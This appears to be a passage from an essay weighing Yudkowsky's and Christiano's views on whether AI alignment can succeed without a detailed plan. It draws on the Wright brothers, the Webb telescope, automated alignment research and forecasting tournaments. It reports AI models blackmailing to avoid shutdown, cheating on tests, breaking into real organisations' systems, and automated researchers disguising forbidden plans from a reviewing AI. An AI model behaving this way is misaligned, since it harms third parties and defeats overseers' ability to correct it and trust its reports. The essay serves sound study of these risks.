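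- **What does it assume, and what would it cost to drop the assumption?** Rapaport (1982), in *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress*, replies to a sceptic who rejected every solution to certain problems because each one required some unacceptable premise. He answers that all solutions depend on premises, so the objection shows only the price of a solution. Engineers cannot give up a law of nature, but they can give up a design choice. Soares's sharp left turn, for instance, is most dangerous if an AI's abilities leap far beyond those it had in training. Christiano objects that developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually grow.
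- **Do people need the thing that it rules out?** Nobody can square a circle exactly with compass and straightedge, but Archimedes placed π between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, which is close enough for most practical work. Yampolskiy also argues that full control is impossible because no AI can obey the order "Disobey!" That is true, but a safe AI does not have to obey it.
- **Does the difficulty return after each repair?** Armstrong's compensation removed the AI's reason to guard its button and left it with no reason to maintain the button. Rapaport compares this kind of trouble to a knot that moves along a string without coming undone. If several different repairs only move the knot, a common obstacle becomes more likely.
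- **Who has tried to prove the opposite?** An introduction to Gasarch's *The Second P =? NP Poll* recalls advice, attributed to the computer scientist John Hopcroft, that people who spend the week trying to prove P and NP different should spend Friday afternoon trying to prove them equal. A pessimist about alignment could likewise spend some of his time trying to build a plan that avoids his own objection, and an optimist could try to prove that no such plan exists.

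## Whether success needs a detailed plan in advance

An optimist who tries to write out a plan for alignment soon reaches steps that nobody can specify yet. Yudkowsky takes such gaps as a sign of coming failure. He thinks of a plan as something specific enough for a critic to say which step would fail. Christiano doubts that worlds where humanity survives have such a plan, and adds in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky seems to have no accurate picture of what successful plans look like.

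A reader of the post found this hard to believe and asked what the plan was. Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in the conversations MIRI published, thought the real disagreement was about how much detail something needs before it counts as a plan. If someone plans to keep doing alignment research until it succeeds, whether that plan has a hole depends on how hard alignment is, which the two sides already dispute. Ngo doubted that detailed plans are as useful for making progress as Yudkowsky thinks. He wrote that the Wright brothers' plan for flight worked even though it would not have met Yudkowsky's standard.

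Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky makes no such claim about plans in general. Trial and error usually works very well, but Yudkowsky thinks people can't rely on it when the first serious failure kills everyone, so a detailed plan is the only hope. Ngo's example is therefore useful only if we know what the Wrights had worked out beforehand, what they learned by failing, and how dangerous their failures were.

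### Newcomb's arithmetic and Langley's models

In October 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article suggesting that flight might be one of the problems people can never solve. He imagined doubling every dimension of a flying machine. Its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the larger machine has to fly about 41% faster to stay up. Newcomb also asked how a machine that stays up only by moving fast could stop safely.

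The Wrights flew eight weeks later. Newcomb's arithmetic was correct, but it applied only to exact enlargements of one design. An engineer could change the proportions, lighten the frame or fit a better engine, and petrol engines were improving quickly.

Samuel Langley's success with small aircraft did not carry over to a full-sized one. Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew small unmanned models more than half a mile in 1896, then built a version big enough to carry a man. He launched it twice in late 1903, and both times it fell into the Potomac River. Langley blamed the launching gear, while many engineers since have blamed a frame too weak for its size.

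### What the Wrights knew and what they learned

Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers in Chicago in 1901 that flight involved three problems: the wings, the power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. The brothers thought the third was the one others had neglected. Otto Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot of the time, had died in 1896 after losing control. So the Wrights knew which problems to work on and in what order, but they had no design for an aeroplane.

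In 1899 the Wright brothers built a kite with five-foot wings to test whether they could keep a machine level by twisting its wings. The next year they took a full-sized glider to the sand dunes near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina and flew it mostly as a kite, close to the ground. Their larger glider of 1901 produced about a third of the lift they had calculated and sometimes turned the wrong way. Wilbur later recalled telling his brother that year that people would not fly for fifty years. He based this on his own failures with a problem he knew as well as anyone alive, but the brothers made their first powered flights two years later.

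The brothers decided to check the published figures they had relied on. Engineers calculated lift with the formula

*L* = *k* *S* *V*² *C*

where *S* is the wing area, *V* the speed, *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* a constant for the pressure of air. The usual value of *k* was 0.005, but the Wrights' measurements put it at about 0.0033. That error alone made every calculated lift about 50% too high. They also built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 miniature wings in it to find better values of *C*.

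Their 1902 glider had the lift they expected, but its fixed tail introduced a new fault that could send it spinning into the sand. They made the tail movable and completed several hundred glides that autumn. They added an engine and propellers only after this. On 14 December 1903, in the first powered attempt, Wilbur climbed too steeply, stalled and damaged the machine. They repaired it and made four flights three days later, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

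Ngo is right that the Wrights could not have written a detailed plan in 1899, when they did not know that the accepted value of *k* was wrong or that the tail would have to move. By December 1903, though, they had calculated or tested every main part of the machine. They arrived at a detailed plan by experiment, so the lack of one at the start of a project is weak evidence that it will fail. Yudkowsky can reply that the brothers flew low over sand, where they survived each mistake and could repair what they broke. For alignment to succeed in the same way, researchers would also need a way to test their ideas in which mistakes are survivable and repairable.

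### A telescope that nobody could repair

NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had to work the first time, because no repair crew could reach its destination 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. It was too large to fit in a rocket unless folded, so after its launch in December 2021 it had to open its mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court on the way there. Engineers counted 344 places where a single failure could ruin the mission. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all 344 worked would have been only 71%. To raise that to 95%, each could fail no more than about once in 6,700 tries.

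NASA and its contractors tried to find as many problems as they could with the James Webb Space Telescope before launch. They tore the sunshield while practising its deployment in 2017. After they shook the spacecraft in 2018 to imitate a launch, they found that screws and washers had come loose. They ran the mirror and instruments for about three months in a giant vacuum chamber at the temperatures of deep space. The flight team also rehearsed the unfolding, and the telescope worked after it was launched.

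The Webb telescope supports Christiano's claim that people can learn a great deal before an attempt that must succeed. It also supports Yudkowsky's demand for a plan, because the engineers had specified every step of the unfolding long before launch. They also knew what conditions the telescope would face, and could reproduce the cold, the vacuum and the shaking on the ground, though not weightlessness.

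Even thorough testing fails if the test itself is wrong. The makers of the earlier Hubble telescope polished its mirror very precisely to the wrong shape, because a lens in their main measuring instrument was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Cruder instruments had shown an error, but the makers trusted the more precise one. Astronauts corrected Hubble's optics in 1993, but they could not have done the same for Webb.

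### Whether the lessons carry over

Christiano says that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that the first critical try must succeed with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding an AI's internal workings that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. He thinks the lack of pressure to finish this work before building AGI makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the science much less.

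The charge is not quite fair to "AGI Ruin", where Yudkowsky writes that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. But he doubts that the information will still hold when it matters. He expects some problems to appear only in dangerous systems, and others to come back in them after a remedy seemed to have removed them in weaker ones. So the main question is how well lessons from systems that can't overpower people carry over to systems that can.

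Deception is the hardest case, since an AI that successfully fakes good behaviour also hides its other faults. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the faults it hides don't change the odds much, because people die anyway if they fail to solve deception and can study the other faults if they succeed. This is a good answer if researchers can tell a real solution from an apparent one and then have enough time to deal with the remaining faults, but neither is certain.

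How widely a lesson has to apply also depends on how quickly AI improves. If developers can revise a remedy at each new generation, it doesn't have to work unchanged from today's systems to a superintelligence. Suppose ten generations separate the two, and a remedy carries over from each to the next with a probability of 95%. It would still work after all ten steps about 60% of the time, or 90% if the probability were 99%. Researchers who find and repair failures along the way would do better. But as a reviewer of Christiano's post observed, researchers learn the most from experiments if systems similar to the dangerous ones exist for a good while beforehand. Christiano's recent alarm about the pace of progress therefore weakens his argument from 2022.

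### Handing the research to AI systems

Most optimists now share Christiano's hope that AI systems will find out how to align a superintelligence. This plan does not specify the method for doing so.

Christiano gave reasons for this hope in 2022. He expected AI systems to generate ideas, find problems in them and suggest changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he expected them to speed up alignment research greatly too. He granted that this does not make the problem go away, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI systems would.

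Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, made a fuller case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Because this AI would only be at human level in their own field, they could still understand its work. And if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, he says, an automated researcher of human ability can too.

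The last step is sound, but it assumes that people could find a method. Yudkowsky would accept that assumption if people had a century to work on the problem. The argument then depends on whether many copies of the system can quickly do what would take people a century.

Leike wrote that Anthropic's Claude was already producing almost all of his colleagues' research code. He also reported an informal poll from about November 2025, in which managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 people with the tools get as much done as 100 without them, the tools make each person about a third more productive. Giving up 10% implies a gain of 11%. In late 2025, AI was useful in this work but far from doubling its pace, although the models have improved since.

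A commenter on Leike's essay worried about the small judgements that research involves. A researcher makes dozens of them in writing a program or drawing a graph, such as deciding which pattern looks interesting enough to report. An AI doing research would make them throughout its work, so nobody could pick out the doubtful ones and check only those.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have divided the plan into stages. Developers would first build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that the agents are not scheming (secretly working towards aims of their own). For each new generation, the agents would then help write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. People would hand over the main responsibility once the agents were better than humans at every relevant task. At each stage, the programme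 has to produce an estimate of the risk of scheming that is low and accurate.

This version is detailed enough for a critic to say where it might fail. One weak point is the accuracy of the estimate. Showing from results alone that a risk is below 1%, with 95% confidence, requires about 300 safe outcomes in a row, but there may be only a handful of generations before a superintelligence. The estimate therefore has to rest on arguments and smaller tests, and people will have to judge whether those tests resemble the real case.

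### Anthropic's test of automated researchers

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported the most direct test so far of whether AI systems can do this work. They gave the task to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

- flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes;
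- giving in to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards;
- obeying instructions hidden in the data a model reads;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- exploiting flaws in how a task is scored;
- concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results but were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

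For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. So improvements in alignment can carry over to new tests and somewhat larger models if researchers measure the fault in several ways.

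Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic says that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six human proposals closed 20%. It also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller difference.

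The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The results are better evidence about cost. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 at the paper's rate of $4 an hour per agent, not counting the computers that train the models. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

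The methods also made the models worse at following instructions, which the headline results don't show. Anthropic describes the methods as leaving the models' general capabilities intact, but scores on this measure fell for all ten winning methods, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. The check meant to reject harmful methods could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

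A monitor found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the confirmed attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a later system might try harder.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The two models score 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so this was hardly a test of a weaker AI aligning a stronger one. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) came closer to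 that harder problem, because Claude looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one.

The study gives good evidence that AI systems can reduce a fault once people have found it and can measure it. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because developers get quicker feedback on what an AI can do than on what it would do over days of unsupervised work. If so, the same tools would advance capability more than alignment, which would be dangerous.

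### Easy versions and hard ones

Models came to look better aligned during 2025. Leike says the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for successful results, worried him enough that he wrote a memo about it inside Anthropic. Some lied, cheated on programming tests or used blackmail in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. Simple changes to training then worked well, and starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the rate of the behaviour seen in those scenarios fell to roughly zero. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) agreed that more capable models were better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

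This is evidence against the expectation that each gain in ability would make current models behave worse, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Leike himself says developers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. When they no longer can, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, although his team spent much of 2025 on them.

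Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, reached a gloomier conclusion from much the same evidence. He distinguishes supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors from making an AI behave well for the right reasons. Developers have not yet faced the first problem, and they have faced only an easy version of the second, since the models that faked good behaviour wrote down their reasons where people could read them.

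In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways an AI might acquire the wrong goals and gave a probability of catastrophe for each. He has since lowered his estimate for an AI acquiring them just from learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training AI systems on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because an AI does better at these if it gathers money and influence. In late 2025 he wrote that developers had done little of this training. A good record before they do much more of it is weak evidence about this danger.

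Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but not leaving the hard parts to it. The automated researcher has to be aligned first, which may require solving some of those parts, and in a race it may not have time to finish. He expects developers will eventually have to get a training run right without being able to check the result. To prepare, he wants them to practise on models in which they have deliberately planted a fault, as the makers of the Webb telescope practised on the ground. He thinks some lessons will carry over because, although a more capable AI may be better at acting well during a test, it is not clearly better at hiding thoughts about the test from researchers who can read its internal workings.

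In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment, it wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This is a problem for Leike's case, which relied on automated audits as the best available measure of alignment. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that no one can complete within the permitted limits. It also found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common over time in its released models.

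Someone who shares Christiano's outlook can count these incidents as survivable failures that developers learn from, and the new tests show that Anthropic did learn something. But the company learned it only after its models had attacked real targets, as someone closer to Yudkowsky's view could reply. On a first critical try, developers need the warning beforehand. The incidents therefore support Yudkowsky's doubts about present tests more than Christiano's hopes, though better tests may still come in time.

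### When a plan with gaps deserves credit

A funder can ask researchers what they will do next and what they expect to learn, but she can't reasonably ask them to describe a discovery before they make it. In 1901 the Wrights could have told her that they would measure the lift of small wings and build a new glider from the results. She can examine the staged plan from the AI Security Institute, but not a claim like "AI will solve it".

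She should also ask how often an unsound plan would pass the tests along the way. Suppose she thinks a plan has a 30% chance of being sound, and that a sound plan passes a test 90% of the time. If an unsound plan would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises her confidence to 66%. If an unsound plan would pass 80% of the time, perhaps because the AI can tell that it is being tested, a pass raises her confidence only to 33%. By this standard, the August study is a strong test of whether AI systems can repair known faults but a weak test of whether they can find hidden ones.

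The researchers should say in advance what result would make them abandon the approach. After 1901 the Wrights gave up the published lift figures but kept trying to fly. They couldn't have done so under a rule that required them to stop at the first serious failure. A rule for alignment has to be stricter about safety. If the agents can't show by a certain stage that the next system is safe, the developers must not build it, even if their rivals might.

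The optimistic plan is weakest on whether developers would hold back powerful AI until the holes were fixed. Asked in 2022 whether that was the plan, Christiano said he wouldn't say there was "a plan" to do that. Many people hoped to delay its use by six months to two years if things looked risky, and had thought about how. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the risk depends heavily on such choices, and that international coordination and serious investment in safety could bring it down to 7%. A developer who wants credit for an unfinished plan should therefore be able to say what result would make it stop, and who could hold it to that.

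## How to test such a disagreement and how to act while it lasts

Forecasters can say in advance what result would change their minds. If Yudkowsky and Christiano had often forecast the same questions, an outsider could compare their answers with the outcomes without having to follow the technical argument. They have seldom done so, but other people have run larger tests on groups with much the same disagreement about AI.

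### What past forecasts can show

A person's past forecasts are good evidence about a new one if both depend on the same skill. A doctor who has correctly predicted the course of hundreds of illnesses deserves trust about the next patient, but not about her hospital's finances. Nobody has a record of forecasting whether a superintelligence will stay under control. An outsider has to judge forecasters by their records on related questions, such as how fast AI will improve or which training methods will work.

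In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano demands that Yudkowsky's intuitions yield better predictions. This is reasonable, because evidence can favour one view over another only where the two lead people to expect different things. So if the last twenty years taught Yudkowsky a great deal that others missed, some events in those years must have surprised him less than they surprised others, and more such events should follow. Christiano offered to forecast any question Yudkowsky chose, or to supply questions himself. If Yudkowsky can't name any on which he would do better, Christiano thinks people should be very sceptical that Yudkowsky's intuitions rest on much evidence.

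Christiano allows for intuitions that come from reasoning. A mathematician may sense that a theorem is true because she has proved many similar ones. But if a second mathematician with similar experience senses that it is false, they should settle the matter by looking for a proof. If Yudkowsky's intuitions are of this kind, Christiano wants him to write out the arguments behind them and answer objections.

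Yudkowsky's view is hard to test against Christiano's because the two differ mainly about a late stage of AI development. Similarly, two geologists could agree about every tremor of a volcano for thirty years and still disagree about whether it will explode. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but according to Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

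A correct view may imply no distinctive forecast until it is too late for the forecast to be useful. But then nobody, including Yudkowsky, has been able to confirm the view by watching events. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's predictions tend to be ones that can only be checked at some later point, which makes his record impossible to assess.

### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question they disagreed on that would be settled within a few years. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school pupils try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. The question was whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would perform well enough for a gold medal under the same time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano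 also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems in that year's Olympiad, just enough for gold. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company and gave them 35 points out of 42, while the Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* collects the announcements. One reader of Christiano's post thought the result came close to a win for Yudkowsky but did not yet meet the strict terms of the challenge.

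Christiano had said beforehand that an AI winning gold should earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, because Yudkowsky gave that event twice the probability that Christiano did. By Bayes' rule, somebody who had trusted both men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. He later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

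One bit of evidence shifts the odds by only a factor of two. A funder who began by trusting Christiano's judgement ten times as much as Yudkowsky's would need four independent results of this kind, all in Yudkowsky's favour, before she trusted Yudkowsky more than Christiano.

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. Only one earlier contest since 2000 had as many easy or medium problems. This makes the medal weaker evidence about AI, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, because Christiano knew that AI would have four chances at an easy year and wrote that this possibility dominated his estimate. He had been more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problems, and in 2025 neither company's system solved the hardest one.

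The result bears mainly on the speed of progress. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden jump in AI's abilities from 30% to 50%. He said he would change his estimates less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. Speed matters for alignment, but a system's skill at proving theorems is not evidence about what it will pursue. Someone can accept that Yudkowsky better predicted the pace of AI progress in mathematics and still prefer Christiano's view of what alignment research can achieve.

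A better test would use questions about alignment on which the two men's probabilities are far apart. They could forecast, for example, whether a remedy for deception in one model will still work in its successor. A wider gap reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose one forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and we want evidence that favours him by ten to one. If he says 16% and his rival says 8%, that takes about 67 independent questions on average. At 60% and 40% it takes about 28, and at 70% and 30% about seven.

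### Who enters a field and who stays

A funder with no useful forecast records might poll the people who work on the problem, but their reasons for choosing to work on it affect the result.

Suppose 1,000 able people look into alignment. Of these, 500 decide that the danger is minor, 300 that it is grave and the problem hopeless, and 200 that it is grave but the problem can be solved. People seldom give years to a problem they consider minor or hopeless. If 2% of the first group, 10% of the second and 50% of the third take up the work, the field will have 140 members. About 93% of them will call the danger grave, compared with half of everyone who looked into it. But among the members who call it grave, only 23% will think the problem hopeless, compared with 60% of everyone who judged the danger grave.

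A poll of this field would therefore exaggerate both the danger and the hope of overcoming it. The percentages are invented, and in a real field nobody knows how strong each effect is.

Departures have a similar effect. When MIRI moved its main effort from research to policy, the technical researchers who remained became a more hopeful group on average, even if none of them had changed their mind. People who leave may also reach a larger audience, as Yudkowsky and Soares did when their book became a bestseller. To correct for this, a funder could ask grant applicants for their estimates when they apply, then ask the same people again some years later, including those she turned down and those who left.

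Money is a less convincing explanation of who believes what. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls it too glib to attribute the dispute to self-interest. Many prominent people who worry about AI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and those who dismiss the danger also want to stay alive. He thinks the two sides sincerely hold different underlying assumptions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which used an algorithm to map the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise finds that people differ mainly about causes and forecasts and less about morals. But podcast guests are also a selected group, and the method maps what people argue without testing why they believe it.

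### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. It brought together 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods, usually up to about two years) and 89 experts. The participants forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, explained their reasons to one another and could win money for persuading others.

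According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a "catastrophe" meant an event that killed more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction" meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates of the chance of each by 2100, from all causes:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
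|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months.

People who gave high estimates of the danger from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that their answers were influenced by a general outlook and not only by the arguments about AI.

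The composition of the groups also matters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. By one commenter's account, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Participants later complained about long text discussions with anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. So the failure to agree may partly reflect how the organisers ran the discussion.

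The format in which people state a probability can also affect their estimates more than the arguments do. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that.

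By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Across four AI questions, the experts assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

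Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple forecast of no change. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous a person thought the long-term future was. A funder could therefore have learned very little from the groups' short-term records about which side was right.

She should not conclude that skill makes no difference in the long term. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, so they could hardly distinguish a forecaster who understands sudden change from one who expects none. Superforecasters earned their title largely on questions of that kind. One commenter noticed that several of the strongest forecasters in a separate 2023 contest put the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster does, but admitted the sample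 was tiny.

Another way to score forecasts about the distant future is to ask people to predict what other forecasters will say. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors propose such measures because nobody can wait until 2100 for the answer. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every danger. Their accuracy shows that they understood the other participants well, but it doesn't show that their own estimates were right, because people who share an error can still predict one another perfectly.

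### The adversarial collaboration on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran an adversarial collaboration between people who disagreed strongly about AI. In such a study, opponents agree on the questions and work on them together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in April and May 2023. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts.

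At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Lack of effort does not explain the disagreement well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The institute also judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's view left out an important point that the worried group had put first in its own account, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

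The omission helps to explain another difference. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, with good reason, because five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being right. But the same arithmetic applies to survival if survival depends on many steps. The two groups therefore disagreed about whether it is disaster or survival that depends on many steps. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after people arrived.

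Some expected disagreements turned out to be small. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people on more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. But the worried group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

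If one person expects a problem four centuries later than another does, they will disagree about almost everything a government should do now. Yudkowsky and Christiano both think superintelligence may be close, so differences over timing now account for little of their disagreement.

### Looking for a shared crux

A crux is a point on which changing one's mind would also change one's main conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley with close ties to the rationalists, teaches a method called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim each list the beliefs that their position depends on. They look for a shared crux that one of them accepts and the other rejects. Then they argue about that crux, which should be easier to check, instead of the original claim. If it is still too vague to check, they look for a crux of that disagreement.

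Suppose an optimist and a pessimist about alignment agree that people can solve the problem in time if, and only if, remedies found in weak AI systems also work in strong ones. They can then design an experiment to test whether remedies carry over, instead of arguing about human ingenuity in general.

Double crux makes people say what would change their minds, which is useful even if they never agree. It works less well when someone's view rests on many small considerations, because being wrong about any one of them would not change the conclusion. The evidence that it resolves disagreements is mainly the experience of people who teach and practise it. A proper test would randomly assign pairs of people to double crux or ordinary discussion and measure which group's beliefs became more accurate, rather than how often pairs agreed, since two people can converge on a mistake.

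The adversarial collaboration is the closest thing to a large trial on this subject, though its participants did not follow the same procedure. They looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The participants expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of their 22.7-point gap, or 5%.

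The questions most likely to change the worried participants' minds were mainly about alignment research, while those most likely to change the sceptics' minds were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything the participants could have seen in 2023. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, were a weak crux for both groups.

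The sceptics could not consistently have expected any question to change their estimates much. A consistent person's estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 1% chance to any event that would raise her estimate to 12%. Such an event could still change her mind completely, but she is nearly sure it won't happen. The institute adds that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

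Another strong crux was whether other participants would change their minds. Treating a well-informed person's change of mind as evidence is sensible, but if everyone waits for someone else to change their mind first, no one will.

### When persisting is reasonable

People have to decide what to do long before they settle a disagreement like this. A researcher who has seen many alignment plans fail must choose whether to work on another.

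The philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul consider such choices in "Grit" (2019). Grit is the capacity to keep pursuing a difficult long-term goal. Morton and Paul argue that people who abandon such goals have often lost confidence that they will succeed, rather than simply given in to temptation. Repeated setbacks are evidence of future failure, so someone who stays confident through them may seem irrational.

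Morton and Paul reply that evidence seldom determines exactly when to lose confidence. Suppose ten publishers reject a novel. The author's friend concludes that nobody will publish it, while the author decides to wait for thirty rejections before concluding the same. If ten rejections don't clearly settle the matter, both can be reasonable. The author has more to lose from giving up too early, so she has reason to demand stronger evidence of failure.

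Enough rejections should still change the author's mind, and Morton and Paul think that many displays of grit are irrational. They add that the right degree of persistence depends partly on a person's usual circumstances. Someone with savings, for example, can cope with discovering late that she was wrong.

An alignment researcher may therefore reasonably stay more hopeful than a funder who has seen the same failures. The funder should allow for this when the researcher tells her how likely the next plan is to work. She could ask how the researcher would rate the same plan if a stranger had proposed it.

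Persistence is much easier to defend in research than in the decision to build a dangerous AI, so the same setback can be a good reason to keep researching and to stop building. A researcher who persists too long with a bad idea loses years that she might have spent on a better one, but a developer who persists with a bad plan on the first critical try may harm everyone.

### Raising the odds without assuming luck

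A researcher can also keep working without being hopeful. Christiano advises people who think things look doomed to try to raise the log odds of success, which are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Doubling the odds adds the same amount to the log odds whether it raises the chance of success from 50% to 67% or from 5% to 9.5%. Someone who measures progress this way can find the work worthwhile without believing that humanity will probably survive.

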